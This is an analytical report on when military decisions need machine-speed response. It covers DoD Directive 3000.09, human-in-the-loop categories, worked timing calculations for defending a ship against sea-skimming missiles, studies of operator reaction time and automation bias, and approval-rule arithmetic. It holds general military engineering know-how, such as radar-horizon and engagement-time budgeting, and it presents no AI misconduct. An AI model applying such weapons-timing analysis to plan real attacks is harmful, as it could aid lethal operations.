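# Which military decisions require machine-speed response

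## The chain of military decisions and the kinds of human control

The time available for military decisions varies widely. The crew of a warship may have seconds to fire at an incoming missile, while a government weighing whether to go to war usually has days or weeks. When only seconds remain, armed forces can let a computer detect the threat, pick a weapon and fire faster than any person could approve the shot. Whether a decision needs such a machine-speed response depends partly on physics and partly on how a force organises its approvals.

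Many proposals for keeping people in charge of weapons rely on human authorization, meaning that force cannot be used until a person approves it. Whether this is practical depends on how much time is available. If approval takes ten minutes, it makes little difference to a staff that has three days to choose a target. But a ship with twenty seconds before impact cannot wait that long, so requiring approval would prevent the crew from defending it.

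Both slow and hasty approval caused concern in Washington in autumn 2026. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the offices that review counter-drone requests to treat their own delays as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November, he told officials to record every delayed or denied request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). These delays came largely from radio-frequency permits, safety reviews and software clearances, some of which take months. An office can shorten them by cutting paperwork, but that doesn't give a soldier more time to approve a shot. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September worried that as AI shortens the time in which anyone can intervene, a person's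 approval may no longer amount to control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### From going to war to stopping a missile

Military decisions fall into five levels. At the highest, political leaders decide whether to go to war. Senior commanders and their staffs then plan a campaign: what the force should achieve, in what order and with which units. Within the campaign, other staffs choose targets, under a doctrine whose current US edition dates from 2026. A commander then orders a strike on a particular target, with a particular weapon, at a particular time. At the lowest level, the crew of a defensive system, or the system itself, intercepts a weapon already on its way.

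Each decision sets limits for the ones below it. Leaders who go to war also approve rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and against whom troops may use force. A gunner who fires in two seconds is acting on choices that other people made over weeks. Even with a fast weapon, some human has nearly always decided something, so it is more useful to ask what the person decided, how long beforehand, and how much they left open than to ask whether a human decided.

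Decisions lower in the chain generally allow less time, because the enemy increasingly determines the timing. A government planning a campaign can often choose when to act, but a crew under missile attack cannot. Still, a decision's level in the chain does not reliably indicate how quickly it must be made. A president deciding whether to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack faces one of the gravest choices in the chain and has minutes to make it.

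### One strike through the kill chain

A strike follows a kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. US forces divide the chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

When a Ukrainian unit hunts supply trucks with drones, for example, a reconnaissance drone's camera might pick up a shape under some trees (find). The operator watching the video identifies it as an enemy truck and works out its location (fix). The drone circles overhead so the unit does not lose the truck when it drives off (track). The unit matches a weapon to the truck, checks for civilians and its own soldiers nearby, and puts the case to a commander, who decides whether to strike (target). A pilot steers a small explosive drone into the truck using the drone's camera (engage). The reconnaissance drone stays to film the result, and if the truck is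 still moving, the unit starts again (assess).

In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war. They count three to six people for a single hit: a pilot for each drone, someone who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to engage.

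A human authorizes the strike in the fourth step. Machines can speed up the other five without taking over that decision. For example, software can spot the truck, keep the camera on it and compare pictures from before and after the strike. A fast kill chain can therefore still include a person, and automating the steps around the commander's decision may give the commander more time to think. But if software has also found and identified the truck, the commander is relying on the software's description of it, and a few extra minutes help only if there is an independent way to check that description.

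### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons describe human control by the person's place relative to a loop, the repeating cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets a person has selected. With a human on the loop, also called supervised autonomy, the system selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and engages targets without human intervention.

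The US military defines its own terms for these kinds of control in the Department of Defense's policy *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates in the loop with "semi-autonomous", on the loop with "operator-supervised", and out of the loop with full autonomy. These terms cause a good deal of confusion because the directive counts a supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon. It defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further human action, and a supervised weapon can do this even while an operator is watching.

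The definition of a supervised weapon also requires that the operator have time to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a defensive gun detects, aims and fires within two seconds, the person at the console can probably stop the second burst but not the first. That person supervises the series of shots but is effectively out of the loop for any single shot.

A weapon's hardware also does not determine its category of human control. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the person in the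 loop. Changing the drone's orders or settings would move it to another category.

Unsupervised weapons are harder to identify. Israel's Harpy, which has targeted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the US definition. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, as autonomous, and Just Security relays reports that it can select and attack targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia closest, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The safest reading is that the V2U can attack without an operator, but that nobody has shown publicly how well it selects targets.

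Speed is only one reason to move human decisions further from the moment of the strike. Another is that radio links can fail. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final targets, but the drones' software allowed them to keep flying and strike if they lost the signal. A third reason is a shortage of people. If each hit takes three to six people, an army that uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month will run short of them even when each strike leaves enough time for a human decision. More operators would ease that shortage, and a link that resists jamming would restore contact with the drone, but neither would give a person more time to respond to a missile twenty seconds away.

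### One shot, a class of shots, a whole operation

The smallest use of force a person can authorize is one shot at one target, like the truck. A larger one is a class of shots, such as shots at any missile that comes within a set distance of this ship in the next six hours. The largest is a whole operation, in which a commander sends a group of weapons into an area with a task and lets them find the targets. The last two are advance authorization, which is human approval given beforehand for a set of engagements limited by place, time, type of target or number.

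*Meaningful Human Command* (2023) develops the idea as "advance control directives", which are meant to keep moral and legal responsibility with people when the weapon acts later and on its own. Under this proposal, commanders must know the system's behaviour well enough from exercises, trials and operations to be confident that it will identify legitimate targets.

US policy accepts bounded approvals but classifies the weapon by how the operator defines the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense gives as examples a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify. A commander who approves attacks on any tank of that model in a valley is therefore using an autonomous weapon, even if the only tanks there are a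 formation the commander could have selected as a specific group.

Just Security describes a case where the line is unclear. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm against it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Just Security doubts that the original human judgment also covers searching the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and finds it unclear whether the commander would be held responsible for an unlawful strike. Advance authorization saves time at the moment of firing, but the attack then relies on older information. It suits an area of sea where nothing friendly flies fast and low much better than a road that civilians use.

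### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The US government explained in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that no fixed level of judgment fits every weapon, type of warfare or function. This judgment covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not have to involve manual control.

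The directive does not require a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing this nonexistent requirement. The Congressional Research Service agrees, adding that US policy prohibits neither the development nor the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The directive does impose other conditions. Developers must test the weapon realistically, against an enemy who adapts. Operators must have controls they can readily understand, and lawyers must review the weapon. The weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, break off or ask an operator for further input. This last condition is in effect a rule for advance authorization, since it requires the weapon to stay within the bounds of the approval.

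The directive adds a senior review for most autonomous weapons. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need".

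The directive comes closest to a rule about speed where it exempts some weapons from this review. The exemption covers supervised systems that "intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" in local defence of an installation with people in it, or of a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people on board. (A saturation attack sends more weapons at once than the defence can handle one by one.) The system may select only materiel (equipment), never people, and an operator must be able to step in. The exemption lifts only the senior review, so testing, legal review and appropriate human judgment still apply.

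The directive does not define "time-critical" in seconds, so somebody has to work out for each weapon whether an attack leaves no time for approval. It also groups time-critical attacks with saturation attacks, which pose a different problem. A time-critical attack may be a single missile that leaves nobody time to think, while a saturation attack may consist of slow drones, each of which would leave ample time if it came alone. A separate exception, for supervised systems that protect crewless vehicles and vessels, has no urgency condition. The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, where the time to respond can be very short.

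Other governments have chosen similarly open wording that does not specify how much time a person must have. According to The Cove, a professional-education site of the Australian Army, Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control".

### The update that was due in September 2026

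The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command, in line with a general policy of both removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and keeping AI controllable, but it does not specify what must change in the directive.

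As of 5 December 2026, the January 2023 text is the latest public version of the directive, and nobody outside the government can tell whether the Pentagon has finished the update or what it changes. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so legislators could know before the public does. A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets dates for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, but the milestones reported in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, do not include a revised directive. Meanwhile, a Senate panel has approved its own rules, as Arms Control Today reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

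Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested that the Pentagon might use the update to relax its standards for lower-risk systems while "retaining" a human in the loop for lethal ones, but no such requirement exists. In a letter of 12 June, US senator Gallego (2026) feared that a hurried revision would reduce testing and human judgment, and asked Hegseth how the new text would prevent attacks on friendly troops and civilians.

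Bondar and Mande want the directive to apply more broadly. They argue that software which fuses sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike can itself select and engage targets, and should count as an autonomous weapon if it does so without an operator. The current text leads people to focus on the drone or the missile. Under the wider definition, reviewers would also have to examine the software behind a planned strike. Staff may have hours to check a target in a planned strike, so the case for leaving the choice to a machine is much weaker than it is for a ship's last-second defences.

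## How to calculate whether a human has time to decide

A short calculation can settle whether an attack is "time-critical", the term that Directive 3000.09 leaves undefined. It takes the time the attack allows, subtracts the time the machines need, and compares the remainder with the time a person needs. There are five steps:

1. Name the decision and the harm of acting late. "Defending the ship" is too vague. "Firing an interceptor at this missile" is specific, and the harm of acting late is a hit on the ship.
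2. Measure the decision window, the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which acting still works.
3. Subtract the time for detection, tracking, transmission and the weapon's flight. The remainder is the time left for a human.
4. Compare this remainder with the time a human needs, which may be seconds for one trained operator and much longer when several people must agree.
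5. Weigh the cost of delay against the cost of a wrong act that nobody can undo.

Missile-defence engineers already budget time this way. The *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* examines how to shoot down a ballistic missile while its motor is still burning. The main difficulty is fitting detection, decision, launch and interception into that short period.

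People often don't specify which decision they mean. In early 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over Anthropic's refusal to let its model Claude power fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had asked the company about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. An Anthropic spokesman replied that every draft of its contract terms allowed missile defence (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael recalls that the company also offered an exception for drone swarms. He rejected case-by-case exceptions because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. That may be a fair objection to a contract, but the time a person has to decide must be calculated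 separately for each case, because a missile and a drone swarm leave very different amounts of time.

### A missile five metres above the sea

A missile that skims the sea stays behind the curve of the Earth for most of its flight, where a ship's radar cannot detect it. Wolff (2022), in *Radar and electronic warfare*, gives a formula for the greatest distance at which the radar can pick it up, with both heights in metres:

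distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

If a radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile is flying at 5 metres, the square roots of those heights are about 4.47 and 2.24, so the missile comes over the horizon about 28 km away.

The other figures in this example are round-number assumptions and do not describe a real ship. The crew wants to hit the missile when it is 10 km away. The interceptor takes 10 seconds to get there, and the ship needs 6 seconds to detect and track the missile. The missile flies straight at the ship at a constant speed, the radar picks it up as soon as it clears the horizon, and sending data around the ship takes no time. This gives:

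time left for a human = (detection distance − interception distance) ÷ missile speed − 6 s − 10 s

A missile flying at 850 metres per second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, travels from the horizon to the 10 km mark in 21 seconds. The machines take 16 of those seconds, which leaves a human about 5 to decide. The table gives results for a slower missile and for radars mounted higher.

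| Radar | Missile speed | Detection distance | Time until the missile is 10 km away | Time left for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the ship, at 20 m | 300 m/s | 28 km | 59 s | 43 s |
| On the ship, at 20 m | 850 m/s | 28 km | 21 s | 5 s |
| On the ship, at 30 m | 850 m/s | 32 km | 26 s | 10 s |
| On an aircraft, at 3,000 m | 850 m/s | 235 km | 265 s | about 4 min |

Small changes in the assumptions can use up the five seconds. A hypothetical air-defence system in the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) has a reaction time of 8 seconds, and a textbook example by Boord and Hoffman, in *Missile Defense Problem*, uses 10. Replacing the 6-second reaction time with 8 seconds leaves a human less than 3 seconds to decide, and replacing it with 10 leaves less than one. However, a reaction time for a whole system may already include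 the operator's time, in which case subtracting it and then asking whether the operator has time to decide counts the operator's time twice.

The radar horizon also changes with the weather. Wolff's formula assumes a standard atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly towards the Earth. Other conditions can bring the horizon closer, or can trap the waves in a layer just above the sea, so they travel much farther.

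The 10 km mark is partly the crew's choice. If the interceptor misses there, the fast missile needs another 12 seconds to reach the ship, which may be enough for a second shot. A captain willing to hit it at 5 km would have about 16 seconds to decide instead of 5, but would probably get only one shot. Even a delay that leaves time for a second shot brings the interception closer to the ship. In an example from Boord and Hoffman, the attacking missile and the interceptor both fly at the speed of sound, and firing five seconds later moves the interception from 26.1 km to 25.2 km away.

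A missile faster than about 1,100 metres per second leaves no time for a human to decide, and even a fully automatic defence cannot hit it at 10 km. The US Navy, quoted in Isegoria's blog post *They both fly low and move fast*, says some low-flying missiles can strike as little as 10 seconds after appearing over the horizon. If the machines alone take 16 seconds, removing the human will not save the ship. It needs earlier warning, or a defence that works faster and closer in.

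### Buying time

A navy can give the crew more time by putting its radar higher, where it can see farther over the curve of the Earth. Ten more metres of height roughly double the time left against the fast missile, and putting the radar on an aircraft extends that time from seconds to minutes. The Navy passage on Isegoria describes long-endurance drones as the most obvious aircraft to carry such a radar.

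The 235 km in the table is a best case, because an anti-ship missile returns a weak echo. Wolff lists its radar cross section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar, as 0.1 square metres, a fiftieth of an F-16 fighter's. But even if the aircraft detected the missile only 100 km from the ship, the ship's crew would have about 90 seconds, minus the time it takes to send the data. To get this warning, the navy would have to keep an aircraft in the air whenever an attack is possible.

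Planners can also run the calculation backwards, starting from the time they want people to have and working out what to buy. In 2004, the US Congressional Budget Office did something similar for boost-phase defence, which targets ballistic missiles while their motors burn. It plotted how the number of interceptor sites needed to cover Iran depends on the interceptor's speed and on when the defence commits to firing. *Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (Williams and Dahlgren, 2022) maps how much of North America an interceptor flying at 4 km per second could protect from a North Korean missile if the defence took 75, 50 or 30 seconds to engage. Leaving aside the time the interceptor needs to accelerate, cutting the delay from 75 to 30 seconds extends its reach by 180 km.

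The time a human has to decide therefore depends partly on physics and partly on which sensors and weapons the military has bought. When an official says that a human has no time to decide, useful questions are which sensor and weapon the official has in mind and what a better one would cost. An enemy can shorten the time again by buying faster missiles.

### Weighing delay against a mistake

Too little time for a human does not by itself justify letting a machine fire, because the machine may be wrong. Suppose that waiting for a person means the defence fails. Waiting then does harm only if the attack is real, and firing at once does harm only if it is not. Firing at once is the better choice when

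probability that the attack is real > harm of a wrong shot ÷ (harm of a wrong shot + harm of acting late)

If firing wrongly and failing to fire at a real threat are equally bad, the probability that the target is a threat has to be above 50 percent to justify firing. If firing wrongly is a hundred times worse, the probability has to be above 99 percent. Nobody can put exact numbers on these harms, but the threshold does not depend on how much time there is to decide, so a shorter window does not justify firing on weaker evidence.

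A simpler test is whether an action can be undone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, proposes that an accountable person define in advance an "action envelope", the set of actions a machine may take at its own speed. The envelope includes only actions that the organisation can undo soon enough, such as disconnecting a computer that is leaking data. The machine needs approval for any other action, even when there is no time to get it.

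Strictly applying this rule would stop a ship from defending itself automatically, because an interceptor's explosion can't be undone. A military version has to consider what an irreversible mistake would destroy. Over empty sea, a wrong shot may waste one interceptor, but near an air route it may kill everyone on an airliner. The strict rule still works well for the steps before the shot. A computer can turn a radar towards a contact, sound an alarm or assign an interceptor within a second, and the crew can reverse all of these. Automating them gives the crew more time to decide whether to fire.

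Boost-phase defence is a harder case. According to SpaceDaily, the American Physical Society's study group found that even in the most optimistic scenarios the defence would have only seconds to decide. It might have to fire before knowing whether a rocket was carrying a weapon or a satellite. Michael considers automatic missile defence in space low-risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". But this assumes the system has already identified the target correctly, which the study group doubted the defence could do in time.

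### Too little time, too many decisions or no link

*Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives three reasons armed forces might want autonomous weapons: speed, lost communications and fear that rivals will build them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists speed, cost and resistance to jamming. A simple test separates speed from the number of attacks, which CNAS includes under speed.

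Time is the problem if an alert operator with a working link, a single attack to handle and no other tasks still cannot decide before the window closes. The force can then buy earlier warning or faster interceptors, and if that is not enough, it can authorize the response in advance. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes growing agreement that people can exercise their judgment before a weapon is deployed.

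If an operator has time to decide on any one attack but not on all of them at once, the problem is the number of decisions. Suppose twenty drones arrive at once, each leaving 60 seconds to decide, and an operator needs 10 seconds per drone. One operator can decide on six, and four operators can decide on all twenty. Besides adding operators, the force can use software that ranks the drones by urgency, or let one person approve shots at a whole group.

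The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* treats the two problems as one. It argues that humans will be too slow when several missiles are inbound, some of them supersonic, and that even an operator who just accepts the machine's recommendation slows the response. This is probably right for the supersonic missile in the ship example, even if it comes alone. Against slower weapons, a few seconds of delay may not matter, and more operators might be enough to handle several at once.

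A broken link is a separate problem from a lack of time, so the test is whether a person would have time if the link worked. If so, the force can make the link harder to jam, move the operator closer, have someone choose the target before the drone loses contact, or order the drone to turn back when the signal drops. CNAS estimates that 56 kilobits per second, the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem, is enough for a human to authorize strikes on targets that appear unexpectedly. At that rate, a 50-kilobyte photograph takes about seven seconds to arrive, which is acceptable for a parked truck but longer than the crew in the ship example has against the fast missile.

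### Common errors

The decision window depends on how far away a weapon is detected as well as on its speed, so treating speed alone as the window is a common mistake. In the ship example, the fast missile leaves about four minutes when an aircraft detects it, while the slow one leaves 43 seconds when only the ship's radar detects it.

Even a time limit in seconds can mislead if its start and end points aren't given. Michael's hypothetical case gives the United States 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Pirate Wires reports that he was talking about shooting the missile down from orbit, so the figure may not apply to interceptors on land or at sea. He added that it would be impractical to station people in space to aim and fire. But a person on the ground could approve the shot by radio if the transmission and the approval together fit within the 90 seconds.

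Some calculations start the clock too late. When an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate Stark in 1987, the crew had two minutes to stop the first missile between its launch and impact. But another US ship had sent Stark the aircraft's track more than an hour earlier, according to a timeline on the blog Station HYPO, so the crew had far longer to decide whether to warn the pilot and prepare the ship's defences.

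A deadline is the moment after which an action no longer works, and planners should be able to name it. The enemy's speed can create a deadline, for example when a launcher will drive away in four minutes. *Meaningful Human Command* notes that armed forces seek an advantage by sensing, deciding and acting faster, but a wish to be faster than the enemy is not a deadline. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the US military must prepare for fast, reckless enemy AI agents that may operate with less oversight. If a staff can only say that deciding in ten minutes is better than deciding in twenty, it has a reason to work faster, but not to remove the person who approves the strike.

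*The AI Risk Spectrum* supports its case for speed with simulated dogfights in which an AI system consistently beat an experienced F-16 pilot, using manoeuvres too quick and precise for a human to counter. This is a good argument for letting software fly the aircraft, but it does not show that a person lacks the time to decide whether the aircraft should attack. Matching a rival's speed is also risky because autonomous weapons on opposing sides could set each other off. CNAS compares this risk to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another too quickly for people to step in and the US stock market lost nearly 10 percent within minutes.

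## How long one person, or several, need to decide

The time a person needs depends on whether the task requires reacting, recognising or judging. Reacting means giving a prepared response to an expected signal, such as pressing a button when an alarm sounds. Recognising means matching what the screen shows to a familiar pattern. Judging means deciding when the signs conflict and no pattern fits.

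*Supporting dynamic change detection* uses a simulated radar task in which participants classify aircraft by five signs: origin, altitude, the reply to an electronic friend-or-foe query, military emissions and weapons. Four or five threatening signs make an aircraft hostile, none or one makes it non-hostile, and two or three make it "uncertain". Recognising the signs doesn't settle what to do about an uncertain aircraft, and in a real air-defence post somebody would still have to decide whether to fire. Extra time helps with such an aircraft mainly if it brings new information, such as a radio reply or a change of course.

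In *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making*, participants took an average of 1.7 seconds to make a simulated flying decision, and about one in six of their answers was wrong.

### Drivers taking over from a car

Some automated cars let the driver watch a film until the car meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis it cites, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Across 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, so results from driving simulators may not match the road.

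Drivers get their hands back on the wheel in about the same time whatever the situation, but understanding the traffic takes longer and varies more. One study in the review found that drivers given 7 seconds to take over still had a poor grasp of their surroundings. Researchers recommend allowing 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate that drivers in these studies took 2.65 seconds on average to act, while the recommended times allowed them 6 seconds more. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) also warns that a takeover time alone does not show whether the takeover was safe.

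Most drivers take a few seconds, but some take far longer, so a system designed for the average driver would give many too little time. A weapon that a person must be able to stop would have the same problem if it were designed for the average operator.

These results carry over best to supervised autonomy, where an operator must notice an alarm and halt a system. They are a much weaker guide to deciding whether a radar contact is hostile. A driver can see the road, has practised braking for years and can usually correct a clumsy first move, whereas an air-defence operator may see only a symbol on a screen and cannot undo a mistaken strike on an airliner. But a trained crew on alert may react faster than a driver who was watching a film. The 5 seconds left to the crew in the ship example are probably enough to press a prepared button, but are at the bottom of the range researchers recommend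 for taking over a car.

### Identifying aircraft and assigning drones

Experiments closer to military work usually fix the time and count the errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, and could change their answer after seeing advice presented as coming from an AI system or a human analyst. The comparison group was 702 civilians of similar age and education from the nine-country experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

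In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. In the trials where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. The cadets' training may explain the difference, though the experiment cannot prove it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts keeping a first answer as rejecting the advice, and the number of trials suggests that some of those first answers were already right.

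Choosing between drones takes longer. Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* describes an experiment in which participants accepted or rejected a computer's advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. Showing them more of the computer's reasoning improved their decisions, but they still did worse with less time. An operator who has to choose the best drone may therefore need more than the 10 seconds per drone assumed in the earlier example of twenty attackers.

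### Whether more time reduces automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice or miss a problem because no alarm sounded. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had people distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them, even though its disagreement was random.

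Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced.

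People are generally more accurate when they have more time, but it is less clear that more time helps them catch a machine's mistakes. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer of a facial-recognition aid, which they knew was right 92.3 percent of the time, and gave a final answer. Final answers were correct 77.6 percent of the time after 2 seconds and 79.8 percent after 10 seconds. People also changed their answers more often after 2 seconds than after 10.

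When the aid was wrong, its advice reduced accuracy by 44 percent after a 2-second look and by 31 percent after a 10-second look. This suggests extra time helps, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the aid made only two errors at each viewing time.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, notes that some earlier studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4 percent under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high pressure, and people did slightly worse with an automated aid than without it.

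Extra time may not help, partly because people don't always use it to check. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants could choose how much of a computer's reasoning to see before they assigned a drone. They asked for the fuller explanation on only 41 percent of missions, and no more often when a mistake would cost them a larger part of their bonus. A rule that gives an operator thirty seconds should therefore also specify what the operator has to check in that time, preferably using a source other than the machine's display.

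People who monitor a system for a long time become less likely to notice when something happens, a separate problem called vigilance loss. Analysts who search sonar data for undersea threats may go through an entire dataset without finding one, according to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* notes that in simulated air traffic control, the controller may fail to step in at all when automation misses two aircraft on a collision course.

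A longer decision window can help an operator who notices late, but not one who never notices. The experiments on time pressure provide little evidence about failures to notice, because they are short and keep participants busy. Hua and colleagues' participants took 22 minutes on average and the cadets typically took 12, whereas a warship's crew may wait months for its first real missile. Shorter watches and frequent drills would probably help that crew more than a few extra seconds per decision.

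### Several approvers

Requiring several people to approve an attack protects against one person's mistake or malice. The time this adds depends on how the force arranges the approvals. They can come in sequence, with each person receiving the request after the previous one has approved it, or in parallel, with everyone receiving it at once. With parallel requests, the force can require approval from everyone or from any *k* of *n* people, such as any three of five.

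Suppose each person takes 2 minutes on average, everyone eventually approves, and nobody's response time depends on anyone else's. Suppose also that the times follow an exponential distribution, which means that the chance of someone answering in the next second, if they haven't yet answered, stays the same however long they have taken. Many answers then come quickly and a few come very late.

| Arrangement | Average time | Time by which 95% of requests have approval |
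|---|---|---|
| One named person | 2.0 min | 6.0 min |
| Three people in sequence | 6.0 min | 12.6 min |
| Three people in parallel, all required | 3.7 min | 8.2 min |
| Any three of five in parallel | 1.6 min | 3.3 min |
| All five in parallel | 4.6 min | 9.2 min |

Any three of five people are faster on average than one named person, because the rule doesn't have to wait for the slowest two. With five people working at once, the first answer comes after an average of 2 ÷ 5 minutes, or 24 seconds. Four people are left, so the next answer takes another 2 ÷ 4 minutes, or 30 seconds, and the third another 40 seconds. That makes 94 seconds, or about 1.6 minutes. Waiting for the last two adds 60 and then 120 seconds, which brings the total to about 4.6 minutes. In general, if each person takes *m* minutes on average:

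average time for any *k* of *n* = *m* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1))

None of these arrangements would work for the fast missile in the ship example. Even if any one of five people could approve the shot, the average wait would be 24 seconds, longer than the 21 seconds the missile takes to reach the 10 km mark. If a target will stay put for ten minutes, approval from any three of the five would almost always come in time.

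A *k*-of-*n* rule is also less likely to fail because someone is asleep, travelling or dead. If each person has a 10 percent chance of being out of reach, a rule that needs one named person fails 10 percent of the time, one that needs all five people fails 41 percent of the time, and one that needs any three of the five fails less than 1 percent of the time.

These advantages shrink when the assumptions fail:

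- **Shared communications.** If all five depend on one network that is down 10 percent of the time, every arrangement fails at least that often.
- **Sleep.** Five people in the same time zone will be slow on the same night. The force needs approvers in different time zones or on different shifts.
- **Reading time.** The exponential distribution has 8 percent of people answering within ten seconds, which is plausible for confirming a familiar alarm but not for studying an ambiguous case. If everyone needs at least one minute to read the request, and the average stays at two, any three of five take about 1.8 minutes.
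- **Discussion.** If the approvers have to confer, as in the conference a US president may hold before a nuclear launch, they must wait for everyone to join and then for the conversation to finish.
- **Attack.** An enemy who knows who the approvers are can try to kill them or cut them off together, especially if they work in one building.

Faster approval rules also let more mistakes through. Suppose each person wrongly approves 10 percent of bad requests, independently of the others. Requiring approval from three named people would let through about one bad request in 1,000, while requiring any three of five would let through about nine. Both figures are far too low if everyone looks at the same faulty software output, because automation bias could lead them all to the same mistake. The extra approvals would then add delay without much protection. Giving one approver a different source of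 information may help more than adding another person who sees the same screen.

### The Chocolate Factory argument

In the essay *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue that putting human approval into a very fast system degrades both the system and the human. The title refers to an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. As the belt speeds up, they eat or hide the chocolates they can't wrap. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and has the belt sped up further.

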